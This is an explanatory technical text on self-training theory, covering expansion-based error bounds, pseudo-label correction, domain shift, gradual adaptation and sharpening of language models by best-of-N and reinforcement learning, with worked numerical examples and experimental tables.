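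The Gaussian example also shows that expansion can fail badly on a training set. In 10,000 dimensions, neighbours lie within 0.01 of each other, while two random members of one class are about 1.4 apart. The class centres can be much closer together than that, at a distance of order √(log d)/√d, so an algorithm that joined nearby training examples would find no clusters. A neural network can still use the connections between neighbouring inputs because it labels every possible input, so training it to be consistent around each example also constrains its labels between examples.

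The bean example with a single measurement does not satisfy the separation assumption. The two classes overlap, so the best cut, at x = 1, has to serve as the true classifier. If the transformation sets reach half a standard deviation either way, 24% of beans lie close enough to the cut for an alteration to change their label. Wei and colleagues expect μ to be tiny, and their guarantee is useless when μ is 24%. The theory suits problems such as classifying photographs of cats and trucks, where a small alteration almost never changes the right answer.

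### Why keeping the errors costs more

The proof is easiest for a single class and a perfectly consistent student, which gives every input the same label as all its neighbours. Suppose the teacher mislabels a share e of the class. Let v be the share that both teacher and student get wrong, and w the share that only the student gets wrong.

By expansion, the neighbourhood of the v points has a probability of at least cv. At most e of it consists of points the teacher got wrong, so at least cv − e consists of points the teacher got right. A consistent student gives each of these the same wrong label as its neighbour among the v points. Hence

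w ≥ cv − e.

Now count the student's disagreements with the teacher, D. They include all w points, as well as the e − v points that only the teacher got wrong. So

D ≥ w + (e − v) ≥ (c − 1)v.

A student that corrects all the teacher's errors and makes none of its own disagrees with the teacher on a share e of examples, where e is the teacher's error rate. A student that repeats all of those errors has v = e and disagrees on at least (c − 1)e, because it has to spread the wrong labels to neighbouring examples to stay consistent. With c = 6 and e = 10%, the first student disagrees with the teacher on 10% of examples and the second on at least 50%.

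The same two inequalities bound the student's total error, v + w. The second gives w ≤ D − e + v and v ≤ D/(c − 1), so

v + w ≤ D − e + 2v ≤ ((c + 1)/(c − 1))D − e.

If the student disagrees with the teacher no more than the true classifier does, then D ≤ e and the student's error is at most 2e/(c − 1). The factor of 2 appears because the student can keep up to e/(c − 1) of error from the teacher and add up to the same amount of new error. c must exceed 3 for this bound to be lower than the teacher's error e, because at c = 3 each part can reach e/2.

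The argument also needs room for the neighbourhood to grow. No set can expand beyond its class, so Wei and colleagues require the teacher to be wrong on less than a third of every class. They define c as the smaller of the expansion factor and one divided by the teacher's error rate in its worst class.

### From the objective to Theorem 4.3

Real students are not perfectly consistent. Let R be the share of inputs for which some point in the transformation set gets a different label from the student. Such inputs can break the link between a wrong label and its neighbours, and accounting for them adds a term to the bound:

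Err(student) ≤ ((c + 1)/(c − 1))D + (2c/(c − 1))R − Err(teacher).

This holds for every student, however it was trained, and the right-hand side is also the objective that Wei and colleagues minimise. Its first term falls as the student fits the pseudo-labels better, and its second falls as the student's input consistency improves. The teacher's error is unknown during training, but it is constant, so it does not affect which student minimises the objective.

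To find out how low the objective can go, insert the true classifier. It disagrees with the teacher exactly where the teacher is wrong, so D = Err(teacher), and separation limits its R to μ. The objective's value is then at most (2/(c − 1))Err(teacher) + (2c/(c − 1))μ. The student that minimises the objective can't have a higher value, and its error can't exceed that value. This proves their Theorem 4.3:

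Err(student) ≤ (2/(c − 1))Err(teacher) + (2c/(c − 1))μ.

If c = 6, the teacher's error is 10% spread evenly over the classes, and μ = 0.5%, then the first term is 4% and the second is 1.2%, so the student's error is at most 5.2%. Neither training nor the proof requires identifying which labels were wrong.

Unlimited unlabelled data would not remove the 4% from this guarantee. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion in a different setting, where a strong language model learns from a weaker one and the two apply different concepts. Training on the weak model's labels gives a biased estimate of the target, and so does refining those labels before training. Another procedure converges to the target as the number of samples grows, but it is hard to implement for practical language models.

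### Repeating the bound

Theorem 4.3 covers one round. Suppose that each student becomes the next teacher and that c and μ stay the same. Applying the bound repeatedly, which goes beyond what Wei and colleagues proved, gives limits of 5.2%, 3.3%, 2.5% and 2.2% in the first four rounds. The sequence settles where the two sides are equal:

e = 2cμ/(c − 3),

which is 2% in this example. Each round multiplies the distance from 2% by 2/(c − 1), or 0.4. The limit depends on separation and expansion, and the first teacher's error no longer appears in it. A teacher that starts below 2% has no guarantee of improvement. Even a perfect teacher could have a student with an error of up to 1.2%, because the objective may favour a slightly wrong classifier that is more consistent.

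The repetition is valid only if the conditions hold again in every round, including the limit on errors within each class. Theorem 4.3 bounds the average error over all classes, so the errors could still be concentrated in one class. Suppose every set of up to a sixth of a class expands by a factor of 6. With two equally common classes, an average error of 5.2% means at most 10.4% in either class. This is below a sixth, so the theorem applies in the second round and all later ones. With ten equally common classes, the same average could mean an error of 52% in one class and none in the others. The theorem would not apply if a student with those errors became the next teacher, although such a student might not arise.

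Experiments on language models also show that repeated relabelling may add risk without much benefit. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) compared two ways of training on majority-vote answers. When the model kept relabelling the data as it trained, training increasingly rewarded agreement even on wrong answers, which could lead to collapse. Training on labels that the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, produced once in advance was much more stable and performed comparably. These experiments don't test the expansion theorem, which also requires the student to be consistent across neighbouring inputs.

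### Consistency without a teacher

The final 2% in the repeated bound does not depend on the first teacher, which suggests that the inputs alone might be enough to find the classes. Theorem 3.6 of Wei and colleagues confirms this under a different expansion condition. The learner uses no pseudo-labels and looks for the most consistent classifier. Giving every input the same label would be perfectly consistent, so the objective requires each predicted class to have a probability greater than the larger of 2R and 2R/(c − 1).

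Suppose the classifier splits a true class between two labels. The smaller part holds at most half of the class, so it expands into the rest. The inputs it expands into have neighbours with a different label, which makes the classifier inconsistent there. A large split therefore requires a large R. Since the true classifier has an R of at most μ, the best classifier's R is no larger, and its error is at most

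max{c/(c − 1), 2} · μ,

provided the smallest true class is large enough to meet the constraint. With c = 6 and μ = 0.5%, this is 1%, compared with 5.2% after one round with the 10% teacher. Even c = 1.5 gives 1.5%.

As in the two-Gaussian loop, the unlabelled inputs determine the groups but not their class labels, so the theorem's error rate is the lowest over all ways of matching predicted classes to true ones.

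Theorem 3.6 allows any c above 1, because there are no wrong pseudo-labels to mislead the student. However, it requires expansion for every set of up to half a class, while Theorem 4.3 requires it only for sets no larger than the teacher's error in its worst class, which could be a few percent. A class made of several disconnected groups can meet Theorem 4.3's requirement but fail Theorem 3.6's. Wei and colleagues note that a student trained on pseudo-labels gets a guarantee similar to Theorem 3.6's if expansion holds for sets of up to half a class and the student is consistent enough.

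### From the whole distribution to a training set

To apply either theorem to n training inputs, we need to know that a network that is consistent around those inputs is also consistent elsewhere.

Wei and colleagues use a quantity called the all-layer margin. For one input, it is the smallest combined disturbance to the network's layers, measured relative to the size of each layer's input, that changes the predicted class. A robust version takes the smallest margin over the whole transformation set. For any threshold t, with high probability,

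R ≤ (share of training inputs with robust margin at most t) + O(√h · W/(t√n)) + smaller terms,

where h is the width of the widest layer, W is the sum of the sizes of the weight matrices, and the O hides constants and logarithms. Four times as much unlabelled data halves the second term. A larger threshold also reduces it, but then more training inputs may fall below the threshold. A similar inequality covers disagreement with the pseudo-labels, and inserting both into the objective bounds the student's true error.

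The number of examples this requires grows polynomially with measures of the network's size and margin. Earlier theories based on clusters used methods that in effect reconstruct the input distribution, and the number of examples they need grows exponentially with the dimension. The improvement requires that some network can separate the true classes with a wide margin. The bound doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network, and its hidden constants make it unsuitable for predicting how many images a particular project needs.

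### Evidence from images

Wei and colleagues looked for neighbours beyond a training set by searching among all the images that BigGAN, an image-generating neural network, can produce. They trained a classifier on 1,000 generated images from each of ten broad categories, such as dogs, birds and trucks. Its error rate was 6.26%.

They then took 200 new images per category and gradually adjusted each one to look for a similar image that the classifier got wrong. For 20% of them, they found one within a fixed distance, small enough that the two images looked very similar. The neighbourhood of the set of errors was therefore about 3.2 times as probable as the set itself. The nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away, as the theory predicts.

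The factor of 3.2 is only slightly above the required 3, and it describes a single set containing all the classifier's errors. The theorem also requires a factor of 3 for every smaller set in every class. The test did not establish how often images from different categories fall within the chosen distance of each other, which determines μ.

The classifier then served as the teacher for a student trained on 10,000 further images per category, with a penalty for inconsistency. Accuracy rose to 95.69%, an error of 4.31%. Theorem 4.3 would allow an error of up to 5.7% if 3.2 were the true expansion factor for all sets and μ were zero. The student also correctly classified 67% of the misclassified images found by the search, excluding those almost identical to the image where the search began. It corrected mistakes more often when they were closer to that starting image. None of these images had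 been in the student's training set, so the correction extended to unseen inputs.

A second set of experiments added the parts of the objective one at a time. The teacher learned from one dataset, such as handwritten digits, and labelled images from another, such as photographed house numbers. The figures are percentage accuracies on the second dataset.

| Labelled data → new data | Teacher | Pseudo-labels only | + input consistency | + wider margins | + ignoring some labels | All but pseudo-labels |
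|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → SVHN | 35.8 | 38.3 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 46.8 | 20.6 |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 57.3 | 60.7 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 93.8 | 28.9 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 85.4 | 92.3 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 98.9 | 83.2 |
| SynDigits → SVHN | 86.3 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 93.8 | 94.8 | 83.6 |
| SynSigns → GTSRB | 77.8 | 85.7 | 90.5 | 93.0 | 95.4 | 42.8 |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 58.7 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 63.9 | 67.0 | 67.6 |

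Training on pseudo-labels alone raised the average accuracy over the six tasks from 66.9% to 71.6%, so an ordinary network already corrects some errors. Adding the consistency penalty raised the average to 77.6%. This penalty finds the tiny change to each image that most alters the prediction, and trains the network to resist it. Training for wider margins raised the average slightly, to 78.8%. The last step let the student ignore the pseudo-labels it fitted worst and trained it to be confident in its own predictions on those images instead, which raised the average to 82.8%.

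Removing the pseudo-labels while keeping the other parts left the student worse than the teacher on five of the six tasks. Theorem 3.6 implies that consistency can be enough, but only for a classifier that minimises the objective. Pseudo-labels seem to help training find a good classifier. Most of the figures come from single runs, and Wei and colleagues picked the best accuracy during training, so small differences between columns mean little. Several of the teachers were wrong on more than a third of the new images, which is outside the conditions of Theorem 4.3. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (2021) uses expansion across the old and new inputs to analyse such cases.

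### When the conditions fail

Errors that fill an isolated cluster are the worst case for this theory. Suppose terriers make up 8% of the class "dog" and have no neighbours among other dogs. If the teacher labels every terrier a cat, the neighbourhood of these errors contains only the errors themselves, and the expansion factor is 1. A student that also calls every terrier a cat gives neighbouring terriers the same label and agrees with the teacher on all of them, so the mistake can persist through any number of rounds.

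If the teacher gets only one terrier in ten wrong, the mislabelled terriers make up 0.8% of dogs, and the correctly labelled terriers around them can allow an expansion factor of up to 10. Expansion therefore depends on where the teacher's errors are as well as how many there are. Scattered errors are easier to correct than systematic ones, even when the systematic errors affect fewer examples.

Wei and colleagues also proved a version of their theorem whose expansion condition applies only to the teacher's actual errors. Every subset of these errors above some small size q must have correctly labelled neighbours whose total probability exceeds the subset's own. If the student fits the pseudo-labels as well as the true classifier does and is consistent enough, its error is at most 2(q + R). This version still holds if there is an isolated cluster elsewhere in the class, as long as the teacher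 labels that cluster correctly.

The value of c is another difficulty, because the objective uses it to weight its two terms. Overestimating c invalidates the proof, while underestimating it leaves the proof valid but weakens the guarantee. In the worked example, using 4 when the true factor is 6 raises the bound from 5.2% to 8%.

Training may also fail to minimise the objective. The objective counts disagreements and inconsistencies, but networks train on smooth substitutes such as cross-entropy, which can fall without any change in the predicted labels. The inequality behind Theorem 4.3 holds for every student, so a small failure to minimise the objective raises the error bound by a limited amount. If the student's objective value is 2 percentage points above the true classifier's, the bound on its error rises from 5.2% to 7.2%. At 4.8 points, improvement over the teacher is no longer guaranteed.

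Consistency may be the hardest condition to meet, because an input counts toward R if even one point in its transformation set changes the prediction. Ordinary networks often have such adversarial examples close to most of their inputs, so R can be near 1, which pushes the bound above 100%. Yet these networks often improve on their teachers.

### Measuring expansion in film reviews

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relaxed several of these conditions. The student only has to give most inputs the same label as most of those inputs' neighbours. In return, the expansion must be robust, meaning that a set's neighbourhood stays large even without a small share of the connections between neighbours. They also require expansion only for sets that the student's type of model could produce, such as the inputs that some linear classifier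 would mislabel. A restricted student can therefore satisfy the condition on data where a more flexible one would not.

Their bound on error correction uses connections in the opposite direction from those in Wei and colleagues' bound. If a consistent student is right on a large set of correctly labelled inputs, and many mislabelled inputs are neighbours of that set, it will be right on those too. Some of its disagreements with the teacher are then corrections. The expansion factor appears directly in the bound, so training doesn't require an estimate of it.

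Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb film reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. A student that could use only those two words could copy the rule. They instead used a linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

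They used paraphrases generated by language models as neighbours. Checking every possible set is computationally intractable, so they trained the student on many different samples, measured the expansion of the resulting sets, and kept the lowest value. The expansion factors here compare shares of two different groups and can be useful below 1.

| Reviews that received a label | Truly negative | Truly positive |
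|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 11% | 33% |
| Expansion from correct to wrong labels | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Expansion from wrong to correct labels | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Minimum for the theorem of Wei and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Student's disagreement with the teacher | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

On negative reviews, the bound predicted an improvement, and the student's error fell from 11% to 4%. On positive reviews, the bound was higher than the teacher's error, and the student did slightly worse than the teacher. The minimum in the fourth row comes from the version of the theorem that considers only actual errors. Only the negative reviews exceed it, so both theories separate the two cases correctly here, though only Lang and colleagues' bound still applies to the positive reviews.

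*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) suggests that such connections come from examples containing both an easy feature that the weak teacher can use and a harder one that only the student can. The teacher uses the easy feature to label these examples correctly, and the student learns the harder feature from them. In the reviews, "incredible" might appear beside subtler praise that also occurs in reviews the rule gets wrong.

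The film-review figures are estimates for one dataset and one rule. The search may have missed sets that expand less, which would make the true factors lower and the bounds weaker. But the method generated only one paraphrase in the target group for each review, so it probably undercounted the neighbours of the sets it examined.

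## When the unlabelled inputs differ from those the teacher learned from

So far, we have mostly assumed that the student's inputs come from the same distribution as the examples that trained the teacher. In practice they often don't, because sensors age and surroundings change. Researchers call the teacher's distribution the source and the new one the target.

A shift in the inputs can ruin the pseudo-labels. Suppose a faulty scale adds 3 to every reading in the original bean problem, so that kind A is centred on 3 and kind B on 5. A teacher that still cuts at 1 labels 97.7% of kind A as kind B. *Safe-Subspace Pseudo-Label Refinement for Source-Free Graph Domain Adaptation* (2026) discusses a theorem about such near-certain errors. The theorem applies only if every class moves by the same amount, and far enough along the direction that separates them. A moderate shift, or one mostly at right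 angles to that direction, leaves many labels usable.

### A feature that stops predicting the label

*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) studies features that correlate with the label in the source but are independent of it in the target. Suppose the bean machine measures size x₁ and brightness x₂. In the old warehouse, kind B lay under brighter lamps, so a classifier trained there uses both features. In the new warehouse, size is centred on −2 for kind A and +2 for kind B, with a standard deviation of 1. Brightness has mean 0 and standard deviation 3 for both kinds. The classifier labels a bean by the sign of its score t = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with the weights rescaled to length 1 after every step. The best classifier for the new warehouse ignores brightness (w₂ = 0) and mislabels 2.3% of beans.

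Chen and colleagues analyse entropy minimisation, which changes a model's weights to make its predictions on unlabelled inputs more confident. For convenience, they replace the entropy with the similar function exp(−|t|). The method is equivalent to self-training in which the model updates its hard pseudo-labels after every gradient step.

This loss can push w₂ down even though it has no term penalising the use of brightness. Suppose a bean's size contributes 2 to the score, and its brightness adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. The average loss is 0.21 with brightness and 0.14 without it, because losing confidence raises the loss more than gaining the same amount lowers it. But if size contributes 0, the loss is 0.37 with brightness and 1 without it, so a larger w₂ lowers the loss for this bean. Across the beans as a whole, a larger w₁ also lowers the loss, and this reduces w₂ when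 the weights are rescaled.

The result depends on the starting classifier. One with w₂ = 0.5 has an error of 15.9% in the new warehouse, and small steps of entropy minimisation reduce it to 2.3%. One with equal weights has an error of 26.4%, and the same procedure increases w₂ until the classifier uses only brightness and its error is 50%. The outcome switches from improvement to failure at a starting error of about 21%. The loop can settle on brightness alone because brightness has a variance of 9, while size has a variance of 5 when both kinds are counted together. If the variance of brightness were below 5, this would not happen.

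For Gaussian features, Chen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently accurate starting classifier converges to the best one, with w₂ shrinking by at least a constant factor per step. Their accuracy condition is much stricter than the example suggests. The starting error can never exceed about 0.8%, and the theorem gives no guarantee for these beans.

A second theorem covers a wider range of signal distributions but proves only that w₂ approaches zero. It requires a low starting loss and a small contribution from the spurious feature. Even with a low loss, w₂ can grow if most inputs have extreme scores and a few have a signal near zero, because the confident inputs have almost no effect on w₂ and the uncertain ones increase it. To rule this out, the theorem also requires the signal to vary smoothly within each group, so that some inputs lie between these extremes.

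The experiments also show both results. Chen and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the digit 95% of the time in the source and was random in the target. Self-training raised target accuracy from 82% to 91%. When they increased the source match to 97%, the starting classifier's target accuracy was only 72%, and self-training lowered it to 67%.

### Following a gradual shift

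If the target distribution differs too much from the teacher's training data for the teacher to label it well, unlabelled inputs from intermediate distributions can help. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) study a loop in which the teacher labels inputs from the nearest new distribution, a student trains on those labels, and that student then labels the next distribution.

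In one of their examples, the source has a positive point at (1, 1) and a negative point at (−1, −1), and the teacher classifies points only by the sign of the second coordinate. As the distribution shifts, the positive point's second coordinate moves from 1 to 1/3 to −1/3, and the negative point's moves in the opposite direction. The teacher mislabels both points in the final distribution, so training on its labels there doesn't help.

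The teacher's labels are still correct on the middle distribution. The student minimises the ramp loss using a weight vector of length at most 1. This loss is 0 when a point scores at least 1 on the labelled side, rises to 1 as the score falls to 0, and stays at 1 on the wrong side. The teacher's weights, (0, 1), give each point a score of only 1/3 on the correct side, so the loss is 2/3. To reach zero loss, the student has to turn its weight vector toward the first coordinate, and every student with zero loss also labels the final distribution correctly.

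Without the limit on the length of its weight vector, the student could triple the teacher's weights and keep the same boundary, so regularisation matters even with unlimited data. Hard labels matter because fitting them requires more confidence than the teacher had, whereas the student can match the teacher's probabilities by copying the teacher. Takahashi's slow loop could use soft labels because its penalty moved the classifier.

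Kumar and colleagues also bound the student's loss when the teacher makes some errors. Let R be the maximum length of the weight vector, and ρ the furthest any example moves in one step, with ρ below 1/R. If the class proportions stay the same and unlabelled data are unlimited, then

L(new) ≤ (2/(1 − ρR))·L(old) + α*,

where α* is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier can reach on the new distribution. With n unlabelled examples, the bound gains a term proportional to 1/√n.

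This holds because any example that the teacher gets wrong after the shift had a score of at most ρR on the correct side before it, and so already added at least 1 − ρR to the old loss. The share of wrong pseudo-labels is therefore at most L(old)/(1 − ρR). The factor of 2 appears because these errors can raise the loss twice, once when the student fits them and again when we compare the student with the true labels.

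If the initial loss and α* are both zero, the loss stays at zero. Otherwise it can compound. With R = 1 and steps of 0.5, the factor is 4, so an initial loss of 0.1% could become 6.4% after three steps, and the bound exceeds 100% after five.

Kumar and colleagues prove that error can grow exponentially even when one fixed classifier would have zero loss throughout. In their construction, successively larger groups of positive examples cross the boundary. The examples already on the wrong side outnumber those now approaching the boundary, so the best fit to the pseudo-labels doesn't move it. An error of 1% grows to 1.5% after two steps, 2.5% after four and 16.5% after ten. In another construction, the distribution doesn't change, but one round of self-training nearly doubles the ramp loss.

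Under stronger assumptions, errors need not compound. For two round Gaussian classes with unlimited data and small shifts, a classifier that starts near the best direction recovers the new best direction exactly after each shift. This result assumes that each step of self-training finds the best nearby solution, which Kumar and colleagues don't prove.

*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2022) replaces the exponential bound with the initial error plus terms proportional to TΔ and T/√n and a smaller sampling term, where T is the number of steps and Δ is the average distance between consecutive distributions. This bound is much tighter for long sequences, but it limits the harm that repeated self-training can do without showing that self-training helps. By the same lemma that the paper applies at each step, a source classifier that never updates has an error bound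 with a distance term no larger than TΔ.

The evidence for a benefit comes from experiments. Kumar and colleagues trained a network on nearly upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Accuracy was 32% without adaptation, 33% after self-training directly on the target, and 88% after self-training through the intermediate angles in order. Self-training on all the unlabelled images pooled together gave 38%, so the order mattered. In a separate comparison, gradual self-training reached 84% with regularisation and hard labels, 46% without regularisation, and 44% with soft labels. The gap between regularised and unregularised students remained when the number of images increased from 2,000 to 20,000.

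The intermediate images also had to be similar to one another. When Kumar and colleagues instead mixed in a growing share of fully rotated digits, accuracy was 33.5%. The mixture changed gradually, but each rotated digit was still far from any upright one.

### Labels that spread between connected groups

In *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, which doesn't require a sequence of distributions, Cai, Gao and colleagues divide the source and target into matching groups, such as photographs of one dog breed in two settings. Each source group and its target counterpart must have the same true label and together satisfy the expansion condition. Among students that are inconsistent on at most a fraction μ of the combined inputs, training selects the one that agrees most with the teacher on the source.

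Consistency forces nearly all of a connected group to have the same label, and the teacher's labels on the source half determine which one. In every source group, the correct label must therefore be more common among the teacher's labels than any other, by a margin of at least γ. Let r be the largest factor by which any group becomes more common in the target. If the true classifier also meets the consistency limit, the student's target error is at most

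max{(c + 1)/(c − 1), 3} · 8rμ/γ.

Suppose there are two classes and the teacher is wrong on 30% of every source group, which gives γ = 0.4. If r = 2, c = 3 and μ = 0.01%, the bound is 1.2%. The bound does not depend on the teacher's accuracy on the target, so it holds even if the teacher is wrong on every target input. The theorem of Wei and colleagues, by contrast, assumes that the teacher labels most of the new inputs correctly.

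Self-training fails when the wrong label is the more common one within a group. Suppose the teacher labels 40% of the source terriers correctly and the rest as cats. A consistent student that follows the majority labels them all as cats, so accuracy on source terriers falls from 40% to zero. The student also labels the target terriers as cats.

In an image test with 30 broad categories, the source and target contained different subcategories. Cai and colleagues used FixMatch, a method that trains a network to give lightly and heavily altered copies of an image the same label. Target accuracy rose from 56.7% to 72.6%, while source accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.9%. The network started from features that already placed similar images close together, which probably helped connect each source group to its target counterpart. If the two are not connected directly, a third set of unlabelled inputs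 can link them, much as the intermediate angles did for the rotated digits.

### Inputs that the teacher leaves unlabelled

In the film-review experiment, the teacher's two-word rule left some reviews unlabelled, including all those with neither word. Lang and colleagues ask how a student trained only on the reviews the teacher labelled can correct the teacher's mistakes and classify the unlabelled reviews.

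Take one true class, and let α be the teacher's error on its labelled inputs and D the student's disagreement with the teacher there. For a perfectly consistent student, the bound on its error on the labelled inputs is

D + α(1 − 3c/2),

where c measures expansion from correctly labelled inputs to mislabelled ones. The theorem also limits how large D can be. The bound is below the teacher's error when D is less than 1.5cα. On negative reviews, where the student improved on its teacher, D was 12% and this threshold was 14%. On positive reviews, where the student did slightly worse, D was 29% and the threshold was 25%.

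Extending labels to new inputs requires two kinds of connection. Suppose the student is wrong on a share e of the unlabelled inputs. The neighbours of these errors must include at least a share c₁e of the correctly labelled inputs, and a consistent student is wrong on those neighbours too. The unlabelled inputs it gets right must likewise have neighbours among at least a share c₂(1 − e) of the mislabelled inputs, where the student is right and the teacher wrong. It disagrees with the teacher in both places, so

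D ≥ (1 − α)c₁e + αc₂(1 − e).

If c₁ = c₂ = 1, this becomes D ≥ α + (1 − 2α)e, which matches the co-training formula for independent views. Then, if α is below one half, a student that fits the teacher's labels closely must have a low error on inputs the teacher never labelled.

To test this condition, Lang and colleagues paraphrased labelled reviews while blocking the two words in the rule, which produced unlabelled neighbours. They then estimated expansion as they had for the labelled reviews.

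| Unlabelled reviews | Truly negative | Truly positive |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion to correctly labelled reviews (c₁) | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion to mislabelled reviews (c₂) | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Bound on the student's error | 37% | 33% |
| Student's actual error | 16% | 29% |

Both bounds are better than guessing, though the one for negative reviews is loose and both rest on estimated expansion factors.

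The student's representation also matters. A student that only copies the two-word rule has no basis for classifying the unlabelled reviews, whereas the SentenceBERT embeddings already reflected similarities in meaning. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a related result in a simple nonlinear model, where the student learns easy features from the teacher and uses its pre-training for harder ones.

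A good representation can also spread errors. Suppose critics often praise horror films for their "horrible" monsters, and the rule marks those reviews as negative. If unlabelled praise for horror films has neighbours only among these mislabelled reviews, then c₁ = 0, and a consistent student can get all of it wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that when the distribution shifted, strong models trained in the ordinary way on weaker models' labels often performed worse than those weaker models.

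In all four theories, the learner can improve because the new inputs contain information the teacher lacked. In the new warehouse, brightness varies independently of size. The partly rotated digits connect upright digits to fully rotated ones, the target photographs resemble particular source groups, and the reviews contain many words that the two-word rule does not use.

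## Sharpening: training a model to give the answers it already rates highest

Sharpening needs no new inputs, because it works with responses that the base model already scores highly but rarely produces. Huang and colleagues define it as any process that moves the model's probability toward responses with a higher self-reward. The self-reward can be a response's log-probability, the share of other samples that reach the same answer, or a grade the model gives when prompted to judge its own work. A fully sharpened model always returns a response with the highest self-reward, so sharpening it again by the same score changes nothing. Training only gets close to this, so in the theorems a model has to put at least 1 − δ of its probability on the top responses, for all but a share ε of prompts. With log-probability, the target is the base model's single most likely response.

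### Why the best response is hard to find

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so scoring an existing response takes one pass through it. Finding the most likely response is harder, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens.

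The obvious shortcut is greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, but it can miss the most likely response. Suppose a model gives the two-token response "ab" a probability of 0.4, and "ba" and "bb" 0.3 each. The first token is b with probability 0.6, so greedy decoding starts with b and produces a response with probability 0.3 instead of "ab".

Lowering the sampling temperature has the same weakness. It raises each next-token probability to a power and rescales the results. With a power of 2, the probability of starting with "a" falls from 0.40 to 0.31, which makes the best response, "ab", less likely. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole responses instead raises the probability of "ab" to 0.47. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses a similar example to show that low-temperature sampling differs from sharpening whole responses.

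There is probably no fast way to find the most likely response of every model. Huang and colleagues show this by building a simple model whose most likely response solves max-cut, the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The model first assigns each node to a group by a fair coin flip, so all splits are equally likely. The probability of the next token rises with the number of links between the groups, and a last token makes responses that end any other way less likely. Sampling from this model and scoring a response are both quick. But finding its most likely response means solving max-cut, which is NP-hard, so a fast method would also solve a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

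Sharpening is useful even when incomplete, because greedy decoding finds the best response once its probability is above one half. A response can't be more probable than any of its tokens, given the tokens before it. Each token in the best response therefore also has a probability above one half, and no other token can be more likely at that step. In the example, training only needs to raise the probability of "ab" from 0.40 to just over 0.50.

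### Two ways to train it in

The first algorithm fine-tunes the model on best-of-N responses. For each prompt, it draws N responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest self-reward. It then trains the model to maximise the log-probability of the kept responses. With enough prompts and a network able to represent the best-of-N distribution, the trained model's distribution approaches it.

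If the top response has a probability of 0.4, it is selected whenever it appears among the N samples. The probability of this is 1 − 0.6ᴺ, which is 87% for N = 4 and 99.4% for N = 10. One sample from the trained model then gives what previously took ten. Most responses have a much lower probability than 0.4, and the sample-complexity theorems are about how many samples are needed as a result.

The second algorithm uses reinforcement learning. It rewards the model for responses with a high self-reward and penalises it for leaving the base model. It looks for the model π that maximises

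E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base),

where r(y) is the self-reward of response y and β sets the size of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_base(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

When the self-reward is log π_base(y), the exact solution takes a few lines. The objective becomes

E_π[(1 + β) log π_base(y) − β log π(y)].

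Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution proportional to π_base raised to the power 1 + 1/β. The objective is therefore highest when that divergence is zero, so

π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + 1/β).

Suppose a model gives three responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Setting β = 1 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives the top response 47%. With β = 1/3, they are raised to the fourth power and the top response gets 61%. With β = 0.1, they are raised to the eleventh power and it gets 92%. As β approaches zero, the top response's probability approaches 100%.

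In practice nobody can compute the constant that makes these powers add up to 1, because it requires a sum over all responses. Huang and colleagues avoid it by comparing pairs. For any two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, the exact solution satisfies

β log(π(y)/π_base(y)) − β log(π(y′)/π_base(y′)) = r(y) − r(y′).

The constant appears in both terms on the left, so it cancels. The algorithm draws two responses per prompt from the base model and trains π to minimize the squared difference between the two sides.

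Best-of-N and reinforcement learning behave differently when two responses are nearly tied. Suppose the top two have probabilities of 0.36 and 0.35. Best-of-N picks the first whenever both are in the sample, because only their order matters. Reinforcement learning instead raises the probabilities to a power. The fourth power makes the first response just 12% more likely than the second, and making it ten times as likely takes a power of about 82. The guarantee for reinforcement learning therefore needs a minimum gap between the best response and the rest. But reinforcement learning can deliberately explore responses that the base model rarely produces, which best-of-N cannot do.

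### What sharpening does to accuracy

Everything so far concerns the score. Suppose now that on every question the base model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and one of the three is correct. Let q be the share of questions on which the top answer is the correct one. A single sample from the base model is right with probability

0.4q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.1q,

while the fully sharpened model is right with probability q.

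Sharpening raises accuracy from 37% to 70% if q is 70%, but lowers it from 33% to 30% if q is 30%. It leaves accuracy unchanged when q = 0.3 + 0.1q, so the break-even share is one third. Partial sharpening moves accuracy in the same direction by a smaller amount. With β = 1/3, accuracy rises to 49% if q is 70% and falls to 32% if q is 30%.

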